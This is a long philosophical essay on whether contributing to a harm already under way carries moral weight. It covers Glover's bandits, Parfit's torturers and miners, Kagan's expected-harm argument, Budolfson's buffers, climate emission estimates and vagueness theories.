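# Does adding to a harm already under way carry moral weight of its own?

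## The question, and four ways one more step can relate to the whole harm

Many harms build up over a long series of acts or through the acts of many people, as when thousands of drivers pollute a city's air. Each participant can say in defence that the harm was already happening and that one more step changed little or nothing. Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, treats this defence as a problem for moral philosophy in general, with examples ranging from climate change to a single vote in a national election. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thought that the problem had grown with the size of societies. He argued that in a small community, a person who does great harm does it to somebody who will notice and resent it, whereas people today can have small effects on millions of others, none of whom has much to complain of. Shelly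 Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that the problem requires modern conditions, since the fish stock in a small lake can crash if several dozen villagers each take one fish too many.

### The bandits and their defence

The philosopher Jonathan Glover isolated the defence with an invented case in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". A hundred bandits descend on a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's meal. A week later they come back, hungry again but with some qualms, and notice that each plate holds a hundred baked beans. This time each bandit takes one bean from every plate, so the villagers lose the same ten thousand beans as the week before. Nobody can notice the difference in pleasure that one bean makes, so each bandit can say of any villager that he did that person no real harm, and the bandits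 leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

As an argument, the defence runs like this:

1. An act is wrong because of its effects only if it makes a difference for the worse.
2. This act makes no difference for the worse.
3. So this act is not wrong because of its effects.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. But it is narrower than it may sound. The bandits tied the villagers up and stole from them, and someone who thinks theft is wrong regardless of how much it harms the victim can accept all three lines and still condemn the raid. The argument is mainly a problem for consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. As Kagan puts it, these acts seem wrong precisely because of what happens when everyone does them, yet each one appears to be permissible by the consequentialist's own test.

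That test seems unproblematic in simple cases. Kagan imagines a factory owner who tips poison into a stream, and a girl in the village below who drinks the water and dies. She would have lived if he hadn't done it, which settles the matter. In a second case, the factory has a chimney so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from it, but there are thousands of factories like it, and people still fall ill. Yet when each owner applies the test to his own factory, it seems to clear him.

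Nefsky sorts the replies into two groups. Some philosophers reject premise 2 because they think the act does make a difference, or at least might. Others accept that the act makes no difference but deny that this leaves "no reason not to do it", so they reject premise 1.

Premise 2 sometimes seems plausible because of a simple mistake, which Glover called a size illusion. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his paper, illustrates it with famine relief. A donor correctly says that her gift will make no significant difference to the famine, then concludes that it will make no significant difference to anyone, which is false if it saves one life. The bandits do not make this mistake, because no villager can feel the loss of a single bean. Glover answered them with a principle of divisibility, under which each contribution too small to notice counts as a fraction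 of the harm it adds to, and not as zero. Each bandit took a hundred beans, so each is responsible for the loss of one lunch, as in the first week. It is still fair to ask whether a loss that nobody can notice is a loss at all, and Parfit pressed that question with a case about a thousand torturers.

### What "moral weight" can mean

Suppose one of the bandits concedes that taking a bean carried some moral weight. He might mean that there was a reason against taking it, which other reasons could outweigh. He might mean that taking it was wrong, all things considered. Or he might mean that the villagers would be justified in blaming him, punishing him or demanding compensation.

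There can be a moral reason against an act that isn't wrong. A starving bandit has a reason to leave the bean where it is, but may do no wrong in eating it. Nefsky, in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, points out that "it won't make a difference" threatens even the modest claim that there is some moral reason to hold back, and that defending that claim would still leave open whether anyone has an obligation. Kagan similarly writes that acts with a small chance of a large harm "should not be done", but he deliberately stops short of calling them wrong, since most of them will turn out to have done no damage.

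Someone can even be liable without having done anything wrong. Nefsky retells an example from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, in which two friends go on a picnic and, while one fetches the drinks from the car, the other spreads the blanket over a bed of flowers and ruins it. The friend at the car is not at fault, but Kutz thinks he still owes the gardener some response, perhaps an apology or help with the cost, because the picnic was his too. Someone can also act wrongly and deserve little blame. A bandit who honestly believed the plates were leftovers acted wrongly, on most views, but is not very blameworthy. So when someone says that his step made no difference, it helps to ask whether he is answering a charge of wrongdoing, blame or liability.

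### Harms that are over and harms still in progress

"It was already happening" also covers both harms that are complete and harms still in progress. A harm is complete when no further act can make it larger, and in progress while it can still grow or stop.

When the sixtieth bandit reaches the plates, forty-one beans are left on each. He can truthfully say that the others are already robbing the village, but he can still leave the remaining beans alone, so he has to defend taking from them. A hundred-and-first bandit finds the plates empty and adds nothing to this loss, whatever he intended.

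Parfit describes the same contrast for a benefit. A thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will carry it to wounded, intensely thirsty men in the desert. If a hundred have poured, the other nine hundred ought to pour too, even though none of the men would notice one pint more or less in the cart. Once the cart is full, another pint would only make it overflow, so someone who knows it is full has no reason to pour.

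While a harm is in progress, people who have not yet acted can react to what others do, which also bears on premise 2. Glover wrote about spirals, and Pomona College gives the example of a political party that loses support because it is already losing support. One abstention may lose the party more than one vote. A bandit who refuses his bean may embarrass the next man in the queue, and one who takes it may reassure him. Those effects are consequences of his choice, just as the loss or saving of the bean is. Someone who says "I made no difference" while others are still deciding is therefore also claiming that he did not influence them.

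### Measuring a single step

These arguments use two competing measures of a person's part in a harm. The marginal contribution of an act is the difference between the harm that occurs with the act and the harm that would occur without it, given whatever else would happen in that case. The situation without the act is called the baseline. A person's share of the total is their portion when the whole harm is divided among everyone who took part, regardless of how much difference each of them made.

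In the bandits' case, the two measures agree if we count the harm in beans. Each man's act removed a hundred beans, and an equal share of the ten thousand taken by all hundred men is also a hundred. This agreement depends on every step adding the same amount, and many harms do not grow that way.

Suppose ten people act one after another, and let H(k) be the harm, in arbitrary units, once k of them have acted. The k-th person then adds H(k) − H(k−1). Here are four ways the harm might grow, with the amounts the first and eighth people add.

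| How the harm grows | Harm after k acts | Added by the first | Added by the eighth | Share of each, once all ten have acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10k | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold at six | 0 for up to five acts, 100 from the sixth on | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Saturating | 100(1 − 0.5^k) | 50 | 0.39 | 9.99 |
| Accelerating | k² | 1 | 15 | 10 |

The harm in the bandits case is proportional. The fishing village is a threshold case, where the stock is unharmed until there is one catch too many, so the sixth person adds all 100 units of harm and everyone else adds none. Harm saturates when each act leaves less for the next to damage. Successive leaks of a secret might each destroy half of what is left, in which case the first does 50 units of damage and the eighth does 0.39 (100 × 0.5⁷ − 100 × 0.5⁸). Harm accelerates when each addition hurts more because of what is already there, as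 when stones are laid one by one on a man's chest. The eighth stone raises the harm from 49 to 64, an addition of 15, while the first added 1.

So knowing that a harm is already under way doesn't tell us how much the next step adds. If the harm is saturating, its being under way nearly excuses the latecomer, at least on this measure. If the harm is proportional, it makes no difference. If the harm is accelerating, it counts against him, because he does fifteen times as much harm as the person who began it, and "it was going on before I got there" explains why his act was worse. The share of the total barely reflects these differences, since it is about 10 in every row, both for the person who adds 50 and for the person who adds nothing.

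The difference an act makes also depends on what the others would have done. The marginal figures compare the harm just after an act with the harm just before it, as though nobody else were going to act later. Suppose instead that the other nine will act whatever the first person does. His baseline is then nine acts, and his marginal contribution is H(10) − H(9). That is still 10 for proportional harm and 0 for the threshold, but it drops from 50 to about 0.1 for saturating harm and rises from 1 to 19 for accelerating harm. If only the number of acts matters, the same figures apply to the eighth person, and the order of the acts makes no difference.

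### Parfit's five mistakes, and the trapped miners

Parfit gave the errors that people make in this kind of reckoning a name, mistakes in moral mathematics, and counted five of them:

1. The share-of-the-total view, on which the good or harm a person does is his portion of what the group produces.
2. The assumption that, if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act are relevant.
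3. Ignoring very small chances, even when they concern very many people or when people will run the same risk very many times.
4. Ignoring very small effects on very many people.
5. Ignoring effects on other people because those people could never notice them.

Kagan rejects the share-of-the-total view as creative bookkeeping, because a person's share is no evidence about what his own act changed. The view is tempting because it offers a quick way to convict the bandits. As Kagan sets it out, if n people together do a total of bad B and a smaller total of good g, then B/n is greater than g/n, so every participant's share is bad on balance.

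Parfit argues against the share-of-the-total view with a rescue case. A hundred miners are trapped in a shaft as flood water rises, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will bring them out. Five people could go, but one of them could instead save ten other lives elsewhere by himself. On the share-of-the-total view he should join the platform, since his share of the hundred lives would be twenty, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved all the miners without him, so if he joins them, the ten other people die and no more miners are saved.

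A defender can revise the view so that the fifth rescuer subtracts from his own share whatever his arrival takes from the others' shares. Each of the four would save twenty-five people without him, but only twenty if he joins. He reduces their shares by five each, or twenty in all, so his own share of twenty falls to zero. The revised view therefore correctly implies that he should go and save the ten.

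Parfit then changes the case so that only four people can reach the platform, all four are needed to save the hundred miners, and one of them could instead save fifty lives elsewhere. His share of the miners is twenty-five, and his joining takes nothing from the other three shares, so on the patched view he should save the fifty. The hundred miners then drown, and fifty more people die than had to. To get this case right, he must also count what his presence contributes to the other three shares, which is seventy-five. That brings his total to a hundred. The same is true of each of the other three, so everyone now counts as producing the whole benefit, and the view is no longer about shares. This leaves the marginal measure, which Parfit states as follows: an act harms someone if its consequence is that someone is harmed more, and it benefits someone if its consequence is that someone is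 benefited more.

Parfit sees no objection to saying that four people each save a hundred lives when there are only a hundred to save, because each does it with the help of the others. A marginal contribution is measured against what would have happened otherwise, so the contributions need not add up to the whole. In the accelerating row of the table, with all ten people sure to act, each contributes 19, for a total of 190 against a harm of 100.

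The share-of-the-total view has a further defect when it is carried over from rescues to harms, because a participant can shrink his share by recruiting others. This should bother anyone who likes the view for its severity. If ten people do 100 units of harm and bring in ten more who add nothing, the share of each of the original ten falls from 10 units to 5, though the victims are as badly off as before.

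The miners example shows that shares are a bad guide for someone deciding what to do. But when ten people have already done the damage and somebody has to divide liability among them, equal shares may still be sensible.

The marginal measure also has a weakness, which can be seen in the threshold row. All ten people have acted, and the victims have suffered 100 units of harm. Without any one of the acts, the other nine would still be more than enough to cause that harm, so each person's marginal contribution is zero. Anyone who looked only at marginal contributions would have to accept the bandits' defence from all ten. Parfit also listed this error, as the second of his five, and held that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

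## Thresholds and expected harm

In the threshold row of the table, each of the ten people can excuse himself only because he knows how many acted. Someone still deciding usually doesn't know that, so he can't be sure his act will make no difference. The standard reply to premise 2 of the bandits' argument in threshold cases is that an act which will probably do nothing may still have a small chance of doing great harm. Ignoring such chances is the third of the five mistakes Parfit identifies.

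The reply is to judge an act by its expected harm, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Peter Singer used this reasoning in 1980 to defend vegetarianism, and Alastair Norcross gave another version in 2004. Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes both before arguing against them. Singer supposed that one new vegetarian in 10,000 might tip the poultry industry into raising 100,000 fewer birds. He wrote that a utilitarian should rank a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens equally with the certainty of saving ten. Norcross imagined 250 million Americans who each eat 25 chickens a year, and an industry that cuts production only once for every 10,000 people who give up chicken. Each group of that size spares 250,000 birds a year, so one person's 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a group is worth 25 birds a year, the number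 that person used to eat.

Both men admitted they had made up the figure of 10,000. They thought the exact number didn't matter, because if more people are needed to change the industry, the resulting change is also larger.

### The butcher's order

Kagan works the argument through with a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Imagine a light over the counter that is normally green, turns yellow once the butcher has sold 24 chickens, and flashes red at the 25th sale, when he orders another crate. A customer who sees the yellow light knows that buying a chicken will condemn 25 more. Real counters have no light, so all the customer knows is that he has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order:

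1/25 × 25 chickens + 24/25 × 0 chickens = 1 chicken

The customer's purchase does as much expected harm as it would if the butcher ordered another chicken from the farm after every sale. Kagan stipulates that the chicken's suffering outweighs the customer's pleasure in eating it, so the purchase is bad on balance.

Kagan goes on to explain that the light is slightly misleading. Suppose 67 people buy chickens one day and the butcher reorders two crates. The fiftieth customer turned the light red, but if she had walked past, the next customer would have turned it red instead. The butcher would have sold 66 chickens and still reordered two crates, so none of the 67 made a difference. If exactly 50 people had come, any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying at home. Whether a customer makes a difference therefore depends on the day's total, not on her place in the queue.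 If the total is equally likely to leave any remainder when divided by 25, the chance that it is a multiple of 25 is 1 in 25, and the expected effect of a purchase is still one chicken.

A customer can work out the expected effect of buying a chicken without knowing the size of the butcher's crate. If the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, each purchase has a 1 in T chance of adding T chickens to the number ordered, so the expected increase is one chicken. Kagan treats a harm with a single threshold in the same way. If n people act and the total harm is B, each has a 1/n chance of triggering all of it, so the expected harm of each person's act is B/n.

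B/n is also each person's equal share of the total harm, the measure that Kagan rejects. But his B/n reflects the chance of causing the whole harm, so it has to change when the agent learns something about that chance, whereas an equal share does not.

### What the calculation assumes

As before, let H(k) be the harm once k people have acted. Let P(k) be the probability, on the agent's evidence, that exactly k *other* people will act. His expected marginal contribution is then the sum, over every possible k, of

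P(k) × [H(k + 1) − H(k)]

In the threshold row, the sixth act brings on 100 units of harm, so any one of the ten people makes a difference only if exactly five others act. If he thinks every number of others from zero to nine is equally likely, the chance of exactly five is 1 in 10, and the expected harm from his act is 10 units, the same as an equal share. If he thinks that four, five or six others will act, each equally likely, the expected harm rises to about 33 units. If he knows that all nine others will act, it is zero.

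So Kagan's result depends on the customer not knowing where the day's total will fall and treating every possibility as equally likely. It also depends on the size of each jump matching the number of purchases between jumps. Kagan defends this last assumption by arguing that the butcher wants to avoid both running out of chickens and being left with rotting ones.

### Budolfson's buffers

Budolfson argues that we often know too much for the calculation to work. In his example, Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. They cost almost nothing to make, so he prints 20,000 every month, though he has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. He sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. If sales ever exceed 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month, so one sale could cross the threshold and trigger the printing of 5,000 more shirts. But a buyer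 who knows these facts can be almost certain that his purchase won't be that sale. If he puts the chance that exactly 18,000 other people will buy a shirt at one in ten million, say, his expected effect is 0.0005 of a shirt, whereas on Kagan's reasoning it would be about one shirt.

Budolfson thinks meat supply chains work in much the same way. Supermarkets and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date and ends up as dog food or animal feed, and this buffer absorbs small changes in demand before they reach a farm. He says such buffers needn't be large as long as they are reliable. He compares the shopper to a voter who has good evidence that one candidate is well ahead, and so has only a minute chance of casting the deciding vote. He also doubts that farmers would respond much if a small change in demand did reach them. Cattle ranchers choose the size of a herd mainly based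 on their land, their finances and the price of feed, so a one-cent change in the price of cattle would hardly affect it.

Budolfson's target is consequentialism, which he thinks can't explain why people ought to cooperate in many cases where even consequentialists agree that they should. He isn't trying to show that people may buy factory-farmed meat. He also imagines farmers who deliberately raise and waste so many extra animals that no single purchase could affect production. These farmers would have removed the act utilitarian's objection to buying their meat by inflicting more suffering. This problem would remain even if Budolfson were wrong about how supply chains work.

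### How far production falls

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, concede that the T-shirt case refutes Kagan's formula as a general rule. But whether buying chicken is like buying one of Richard's T-shirts is an empirical question, and there are figures that bear on it. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated how far total consumption falls when someone gives up one unit of an animal product. Tomasik (2009), in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, reports their results from a draft of their book:

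| One unit given up | Fall in total consumption |
|---|---|
| Pound of milk | 0.56 lb |
| Pound of beef | 0.68 lb |
| Pound of veal | 0.69 lb |
| Pound of pork | 0.74 lb |
| Pound of chicken | 0.76 lb |
| Egg | 0.91 egg |

The figures are below one because lower demand reduces the price, and other people then buy more. They are estimates of how a whole market responds, so on their own they don't refute Budolfson, who can agree that a million purchases matter and still deny that one does. Isaacs and colleagues offer two arguments that if many purchases matter together, a single purchase matters too.

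According to the first argument, if a million extra purchases, scattered across the United States over a week, lead farms to raise 760,000 more chickens, the expected effects of the successive purchases must add up to 760,000, so they can't all be close to zero. If the first purchase's expected effect is close to zero, some later purchases must have much larger ones. But a million purchases is fewer than three per supermarket, and an average supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week. It is hard to see why a purchase in one town should matter far more once a few people in other towns have bought a chicken.

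Their second argument allows for large buffers and relies on the shopper's ignorance. Nobody knows to the nearest million how many chickens Americans will eat this year. If every total within a wide range is equally likely, the intermediate terms in the formula above cancel. The expected effect of one purchase is then the total rise in production across the range divided by the number of purchases in it, which is the average effect, even if production rises unevenly. They also consider a case where the totals are not equally likely, using a bell curve centred on 9.6 billion chickens with a standard deviation of 10 million. Assuming that a million extra purchases never add more than two million birds, one purchase adds at least 0.68 of a chicken in expectation. They warn against taking that number literally, but for Budolfson to be right, the true number would have to be many times smaller.

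They also answer the objection that a long supply chain loses the signal from a single purchase. Suppose retailers send their orders to the wholesaler by carrier pigeon, and one message in ten arrives. The wholesaler then contacts the farm by skywriting, which also works one time in ten. This reduces the expected effect of one purchase to a hundredth of what it was, but it reduces the expected effect of a million purchases by the same proportion. So if a million purchases do have a large effect, the chain can't be losing nearly all of the signal. If many households turning off their lights would proportionately reduce the electricity that power stations generate, the same reply works against Budolfson's claim that one household doing so has essentially no expected effect.

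The T-shirt example also conflates waste with insensitivity to changes in sales. Isaacs and colleagues imagine one shop that orders as many chickens as it expects to sell, and another that always orders a thousand more. The second wastes far more meat, but both change their orders by the same amount when sales change. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, make a similar point. A buffer that has to run down before the shop reorders is a threshold of the kind Kagan described, while a buffer that stays constant is unaffected by what anyone buys. A shopper can't learn from either kind of buffer how near the shop is to its next order, and she has nothing like the polls a voter can read.

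McMullen and Halteman accept that most farmers absorb a fall in price and carry on. The response comes from farmers who were barely making a living and now fail to get a contract or have to wait longer for the next delivery of chicks. McMullen and Halteman expect this response to take between six months and a year.

Budolfson's critics have the stronger case on chickens, though his objection still holds for anyone with the right information. Isaacs and colleagues accept that an employee who knows her store's sales and ordering policy might be able to buy a chicken with almost no expected effect. They also discuss a fast-food chain, invented by the philosopher Andrew Chignell, that has placed the same monthly order for ten years because demand has always stayed between two thresholds. Even then, they calculate, buying a chicken's worth of sandwiches has an expected effect of more than 0.08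 of a chicken. That might be too little to make the purchase wrong if the harm and the benefit were otherwise fairly close. If the chicken's suffering is far worse than the loss of a meal, an expected effect of even a quarter of a chicken is enough to make it wrong.

### Emissions

The same reasoning applies to carbon dioxide if a small addition might push the atmosphere past a point at which some further harm occurs. In *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Venkatesh (2023) cites the philosopher John Broome's estimate that a drive in an SUV does about one dollar's worth of expected harm.

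John Nolt (2011), in *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two future people. He calculated one American's share of total emissions, then took the same share of an assumed number of victims. This average measures the harm one person adds only if a tonne he emits does about as much harm as a tonne emitted by anyone else. Daniel Bressler (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Carbon*, estimated the marginal effect directly by adding emissions to a model of the climate and the economy. His central estimate was one extra death by 2100 for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. About three and a half Americans emit that much in their lifetimes, so each causes roughly 0.29 of a death on this estimate. The figure is lower than Nolt's partly because Bressler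 counted only temperature-related deaths and stopped at the end of the century.

Some philosophers start from the opposite intuition. *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* holds that no single individual could cause or avert the harms of climate change. If "the harms" means all of the harm, the claim is true and compatible with what Broome and Bressler say about how much one person adds.

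Venkatesh thinks the estimates are too high for a different reason. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, firms must buy permits to emit, and the number of permits is limited. If I cut my emissions, the firms that supply me will need fewer permits, and other firms can buy the spare ones and emit the same amount. Cutting my emissions by a tonne therefore probably reduces the total by less than a tonne. Venkatesh doesn't claim that this cancels the whole benefit, since many emissions require no permit.

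### When the threshold is long past or far off

Kagan considers a case in which the harm is well established and the agent knows it. A customer learns from a reliable source that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. He would be the 67th, so he knows that his purchase won't add to the order. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to his buying the chicken, unless it encourages other people to buy chicken.

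So "it was already happening" can be a good defence, but only if the agent has something like that phone call. He needs to know that the final total will be well clear of any threshold, and he can rarely infer that from the fact that a harm has begun. In Kagan's fishing village, someone who takes a fish after the stock has crashed can't cause the crash, but he might remove one of the last few fish from which the stock could have recovered. The atmosphere presumably has many harmful thresholds still ahead, and nobody knows exactly where they are.

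The villager who takes the first extra fish can defend himself by pointing out that the threshold is far off only if he has good reason to think that the others will stop well short of it. Kagan used the example of the 67 customers to show that an agent's place in the queue is irrelevant. If several dozen neighbours are going to follow the villager, the final total may be right at the threshold, and then his fish matters as much as the last one.

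Richard Chappell, in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020), accepts verdicts like Kagan's and doesn't think they are a problem for consequentialism. He says that if everyone else is certain to bring about the harm whatever I do, a theory that implies I shouldn't bother is correct, and the others are at fault. On his view, there would be a real problem only if people who all followed the theory together produced an outcome that was bad by the theory's own standards.

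Chappell argues that Budolfson's buffers don't create that problem. Let B be the number of people who would have to change their behaviour to break through the buffer, and C the number who would be willing to change if morality required it. If B is greater than C, the willing people can't make a difference even together, so the theory is right to excuse all of them. If C is at least as great as B, he thinks none of them has good reason to be very confident that the buffer will hold.

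The second half of this argument overlooks a case. Suppose that 500 people acting together could break the buffer and 1,000 are willing to, but each has learned over the years that none of the others ever changes their behavior. Each then has excellent reason to think the buffer will hold. This is known overdetermination, and in Chappell's argument only greater uncertainty would remove it.

### Chappell's five fallacies

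In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell goes further and lists five mistakes that lead people to think that many acts can do harm together when no single act makes any difference:

1. Rounding to zero: treating a tiny chance of a huge effect as no chance at all.
2. The chunky fallacy: claiming that a system responds to large changes but not to small ones, although enough small changes add up to a large one.
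3. The first-increment fallacy: generalising from the first step in a series when that step isn't typical.
4. The verbal vagueness fallacy: taking a vague description, such as "healthy" for a fish stock, as evidence that the underlying facts are vague too.
5. The fluctuation fallacy: concluding that there is no threshold because luck affects where it falls.

The second is a fallacy because, as Isaacs and colleagues said of the million purchases, the steps have to add up to the total. The fifth is also a fallacy, and luck can even strengthen the argument from expected harm. If the weather affects how many fish the lake can spare, more of the villagers' possible totals might turn out to be the fatal one, and it is harder for anyone to be sure that the actual total is not close to it. The fourth is more contentious, because Nefsky holds that in some cases there is no precise point at which one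 more step makes things worse.

The first and third are mistakes only in some circumstances. Isaacs and colleagues cite psychologists who found that people often round small probabilities down to zero when they judge expected effects by intuition. But someone buying one of Richard's T-shirts can multiply the tiny chance by the 5,000 shirts and still get almost nothing. And a person who knows that he is taking the first step and that nobody will follow him should use the figure for that step. Chappell's list omits the reverse mistake of applying an average to a step that the agent knows isn't average. Budolfson found this mistake in Kagan's argument.

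Chappell ends by asking for an argument for "problematic inefficacy" that avoids all five. Venkatesh's permit example is a plausible candidate. The person who cuts his emissions isn't ignoring a small chance, and no vague threshold is involved. His cut makes little difference because it frees a permit that a firm will use. Chappell could reply that the theory is right and the firm is at fault, as he says of people who are determined to do harm whatever anyone else does. But the firm could also say that its choice makes little difference, since another firm would have bought the permit otherwise.

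## Steps too small for anyone to notice

The chance of crossing a threshold is a reason not to buy a chicken only if a threshold exists. The bandits don't seem to face one, since no villager would notice the loss of a single bean. Parfit made the problem harder by replacing beans with pain. Glover could count a bean as a fraction of a lunch because it is still food even if nobody misses it. It is less clear what a fraction of a pain is if nobody can feel it.

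### The Harmless Torturers

Parfit compares two ways of running a torture chamber. In the first, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim, who starts the day in mild pain. The torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but ends up in severe pain. In the second, each torturer presses a button once, which turns the switch by one step on all thousand machines. The victims end up in the same severe pain, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

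Under both methods each torturer causes a thousand turns a day, and the victims can't tell which method is in use. Under the old method, a torturer who stayed at home spared one person a day of agony. Now his absence leaves a thousand people with 999 turns each instead of 1,000, and none of them notices any improvement. Each of the old victims could also identify one man as the cause of his pain, which none of the new victims can do.

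Parfit held that the new torturers act wrongly too, and it is hard to disagree. Otherwise a prison governor could clear his whole staff of wrongdoing by rewiring the machines, even though the prisoners would suffer just as much. The New Statesman (2025) begins its account of the case with a single torturer who turns a dial from one to 1,000. Nobody would excuse him on the grounds that each notch was too small to notice. It seems clear that this excuse also fails when the notches are divided among a thousand people, but it is harder to explain why.

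Parfit's own explanation, which was also his answer to the second of the five mistakes, was that each press belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Nefsky asks what puts a particular press in that set. A torturer can say that the other 999 presses are the harmful set, because the pain would be just as bad without his. Parfit proposed further principles to settle which acts belong to the set, but he later admitted that they excluded the acts he was trying to capture. The alternative is to argue that each press does make a difference.

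### Kagan's argument that some switch must hurt

Kagan simplifies the case to one victim and a thousand people who each control one switch. With no switches on, the victim feels no pain. With all of them on, he is in agony. Suppose 777 switches are on and somebody flips one more. If that makes no difference to the pain, and the same is true at every other point in the series, then each person's act has an expected harm of zero, and the reasoning about chickens doesn't help. Kagan argues that no such series can exist:

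1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that no switch ever changes how the victim feels.
2. With no switches on, he says that he is not in pain.
3. One switch makes no difference to how he feels, so with one switch on he would give the same answer.
4. The same reasoning takes us from one switch to two, from two to three, and so on.
5. So with all thousand switches on, he would still say that he is not in pain.
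6. But with all thousand on, he is in agony and says so.
7. So at least one switch changes how he feels.

The conclusion still holds if we add more switches. If a million smaller steps lead from no pain to agony, at least one of them must feel different from the one before.

Kagan suggests that the victim might become less confident that he is in no pain, then unsure, then report very mild discomfort. Kagan doesn't claim that the first switch hurts, or that a later one suddenly takes the victim from comfort to pain. At one step the victim might report discomfort ten times out of a hundred, and at the next eleven. A change that small is easy to miss, which would explain why people think no switch makes a difference.

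One might object that a change in the victim's answers shows only that the two states differ somehow, not that he can perceive the difference. Kagan replies that the answers are spontaneous reports of how the victim feels, so if they differ, his feelings differ. Kagan also thinks the victim might miss a difference between two neighbouring states when he compares them directly, but detect it by comparing each with a third state. States 66 and 67 might feel alike when he compares them with each other, while only state 67 feels different from state 0.

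If Kagan is right, this is another case with thresholds in unknown places. Suppose the pain rises from 0 to 100 units in fifty felt steps of 2 units each, and a torturer doesn't know where those steps fall. He has a 50 in 1,000 chance of adding 2 units to a victim's pain, so the expected harm to one victim is 0.1 units. In Parfit's version his button affects a thousand victims, so the total expected harm is 100 units, which is one victim's full pain and the amount each torturer inflicted in the old days.

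Nefsky doubts that such a calculation gives people enough reason to hold back. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports her complaint that these cases offer only a tiny chance of making a difference, or a chance of making only a tiny difference. This fits Kagan's single victim, who has a 5 per cent chance of feeling very slightly worse. It is less persuasive against Parfit's version. If the noticeable steps come at different presses for different victims, about fifty of the thousand will feel each press.

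### Nefsky's reply and the problem of the heap

Nefsky argued in a 2011 reply to Kagan that he had not shown that there must be a sharp step. Zach Barnett explains in *No Free Lunch* (2018) that she distinguished two versions of Kagan's argument. The first is directly about the victim's pain. If no step makes it worse, it can't be worse at the end. Nefsky objects that this is a sorites argument, and that Kagan can't treat a paradox as a straightforward proof that vague boundaries don't exist. The second version relies on the victim's answers about his pain, which must change at some step. But she sees no reason to assume that his answers track his sensations perfectly.

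The sorites paradox takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that a million grains don't make a heap either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), most philosophers who work on the paradox think the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about what it is. "In pain" looks vague in the same way as "heap", so the main theories of vagueness bear on the case of the torturers.

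Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries which we can't discover. On their view, one particular switch takes the victim from not being in pain to being in pain, and nobody can know which. This suits Kagan, whose calculation needs unknown thresholds. The drawback is that epistemicists must accept that the ordinary use of the word "pain" somehow fixes an exact boundary that no speaker could find.

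Supervaluationists say that our use of a vague word leaves its boundary unsettled, and that a statement is true if it comes out true wherever we could reasonably draw the line. Suppose we could reasonably say that pain begins anywhere between the 200th and the 300th switch. Then it is true that some switch put the victim in pain, since that holds wherever we draw the line. But it is neither true nor false that the 250th switch did. The person who flipped it therefore can't truthfully say that he didn't put the victim in pain, as his defence requires, though nobody can truthfully say that he did.

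If truth comes in degrees, as some philosophers think, "he is in pain" may become slightly truer with every switch. But the degree to which that sentence is true need not match how much he suffers, so this doesn't establish Parfit's view that each switch hurts a little.

Contextualists offer Nefsky more support. On one version, a person who goes through the series step by step eventually changes his verdict, and he then becomes disposed to change his verdict on the few steps just before it too, so he never judges two neighbouring states differently when he considers them together. If pain reports work like this, the victim's answer may change because he has started to classify his sensations differently, even if the latest switch didn't change the sensations themselves. That can't explain the whole series, since the sensations themselves differ between comfort and agony.

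Kagan anticipated the comparison with heaps. He says that his argument leaves the sorites paradox untouched, because a grain might make a perceptible difference to a pile without turning it into a heap. He claims only that some neighbouring states feel different, regardless of where the word "pain" begins to apply. But this defence again raises the question of what it means for two states to feel the same. If it means that the victim can't tell them apart, a series of steps that each feel the same can still lead to a state that feels different, which Kagan's argument has to rule out. The victim may be unable to tell state 66 from 67, or 67 from 68, and still be able to tell 66 from 68.

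In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Mattias Gunnemyr argues that epistemicism, supervaluationism and three-valued logic, which adds a value between true and false, all imply that there is a threshold in every case of this kind. Nefsky therefore hasn't shown that Kagan's conclusion is wrong. But Gunnemyr doesn't think the threshold has to be perceptible, so if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it may do no morally relevant harm. He finds that two ways of repairing Kagan's argument rely on unsafe assumptions. One assumes that if the victim can't perceive the difference between any two neighbouring states in a series, they can't perceive the difference between the first and the last. The other assumes that the victim can always detect a difference between two states by comparing both with a third. The argument therefore depends on whether a difference in pain can matter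 when the person in pain can't detect it.

### Harm without noticing

Parfit thought that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with him that people shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of others, but she calls his three main arguments for counting them "highly questionable". One of these arguments appeals to unnoticed changes in pain.

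Kagan objects to the idea of unnoticed pain because, he argues, what matters about pain is how it feels. He allows that a toxin could harm someone by damaging his health without his noticing, but in the torture case the harm is the pain itself. If the extra current makes the victim's nerves fire faster without making him feel any worse, Kagan doubts that it even makes sense to say his pain has increased.

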